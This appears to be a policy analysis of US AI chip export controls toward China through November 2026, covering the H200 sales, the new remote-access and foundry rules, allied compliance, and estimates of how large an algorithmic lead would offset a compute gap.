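Washington itself was divided over whether to sell China advanced chips. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, then its second-best AI chip, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. His administration argued that the sales would make Huawei and other Chinese companies less eager to catch up. The former security official Stewart Baker calls this hope "a delusion" in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security concerns* (2025), arguing that China would keep building its own chip industry anyway. McGuire and his co-authors warned that the sales could advance China's computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone.

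In January 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block AI chip exports to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). In November the committee published licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). More than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military, McGuire says in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

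Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. A Commerce official told Congress in July that China had received "very few" H200s, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) found that the records listed several of the largest orders as "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has stopped deliveries. The approvals are therefore better evidence of disagreement in Washington than of a change in the balance of compute. They also make it harder for American officials to ask the Netherlands or Japan to give up sales to China.

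### The November 2026 rules

On 16 November 2026, as Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department closed a gap in its export controls that had let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of processing power. The limit equals about 760 H200s, though the department had approved hundreds of thousands for China itself. Exporters also need licences to sell to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

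The rule also now requires foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, to presume that any chip made with 16- or 14-nanometre or newer methods is subject to AI export controls unless an approved designer certifies otherwise. Phones and cars use such chips too. TSMC held back some shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked them, according to Tom's Hardware. Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026) reports that Samsung also suspended some deliveries to China.

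The United States can make foreign companies comply because their factories depend on American machines and software. In 2025 it withdrew an exemption that had let Samsung and SK Hynix freely send such machines to their plants in China. SK Hynix made about 35 per cent of its DRAM, a common type of memory chip, in China (Liu, 2025, *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*). South Korea said it would press Washington to limit the damage. The historian Chris Miller warned that Chinese toolmakers might benefit (Outlook Business, *US Revokes Export Exemptions for Samsung & SK Hynix*).

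The rule harms some partners who have little say in it. Chip designers in Israel cannot use the easier "authorized" status available in most allied countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so they face immediate disruption unless Washington has already approved them. The rule shows that the United States can get allied companies to act together quickly, but it is less clear whether allied governments would accept such harm for years, especially if Chinese AI were better than American AI and Washington had less to offer them.

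### What the coalition could do if China led

Pooling compute would help most if American companies did it. If five American labs had equal amounts, together they could train a model with five times as much compute as any could use alone, which is about a year's growth in training compute at the recent pace. They would have to share trade secrets and connect data centres built for different systems, and the government might have to order them to do so. Allied governments could add electricity, sites and money.

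The coalition could also stop selling chipmaking machines to China and servicing the ones it has, and close its markets to Chinese AI and the goods made with it. This would slow China's growth in compute. China would probably retaliate by restricting mineral exports, starting with those to whichever ally seemed most likely to give in.

American labs could save money by learning from any Chinese model they could use, as Chinese labs reportedly learn from American ones. If China kept its best models secret, American labs would depend more on spying and on rediscovering the methods themselves.

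Bargaining might work while China had only a small lead and still needed foreign machines. The coalition could offer machines and market access in return for limits on military AI, verified by inspections. China would have good reason to negotiate with each government separately, as it did with the United States over minerals and Canada over cars.

### How large or long a lead would have to be

A lead in methods can make up for a shortage of chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a lead of six to nine months, the size of America's today, would be equivalent to having only 1.7 to 2.2 times as much compute. China would need a lead of about 19 months to offset a fivefold compute disadvantage, and 32 months to offset the sixteenfold gap between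 the top labs.

These estimates are rough. The halving time could plausibly be from five to 14 months, so China would need a lead of between one and nearly three years to offset a fivefold gap. If AI made research ten times faster in China alone, China could make 19 months of progress in about two months. China would still have to keep the methods secret long enough to use them.

China would take longer to overtake the coalition's economy. If the coalition grew by 2 per cent a year and China by 10 per cent, China would need about 16 years to catch up at market exchange rates and nine at purchasing-power parity. If China grew by 30 per cent a year, it would need five years at market rates and three at purchasing-power parity. Pimpale estimates that a disarming nuclear strike would also take two to five years to prepare.

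China would need a much smaller lead if the coalition broke up. If Washington made a separate peace and stopped sharing its AI, the other members would still produce more than China, but they would have at most 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power to China's 15. China could therefore surpass them in computing power without any lead in methods, though it would still face British and French nuclear submarines.
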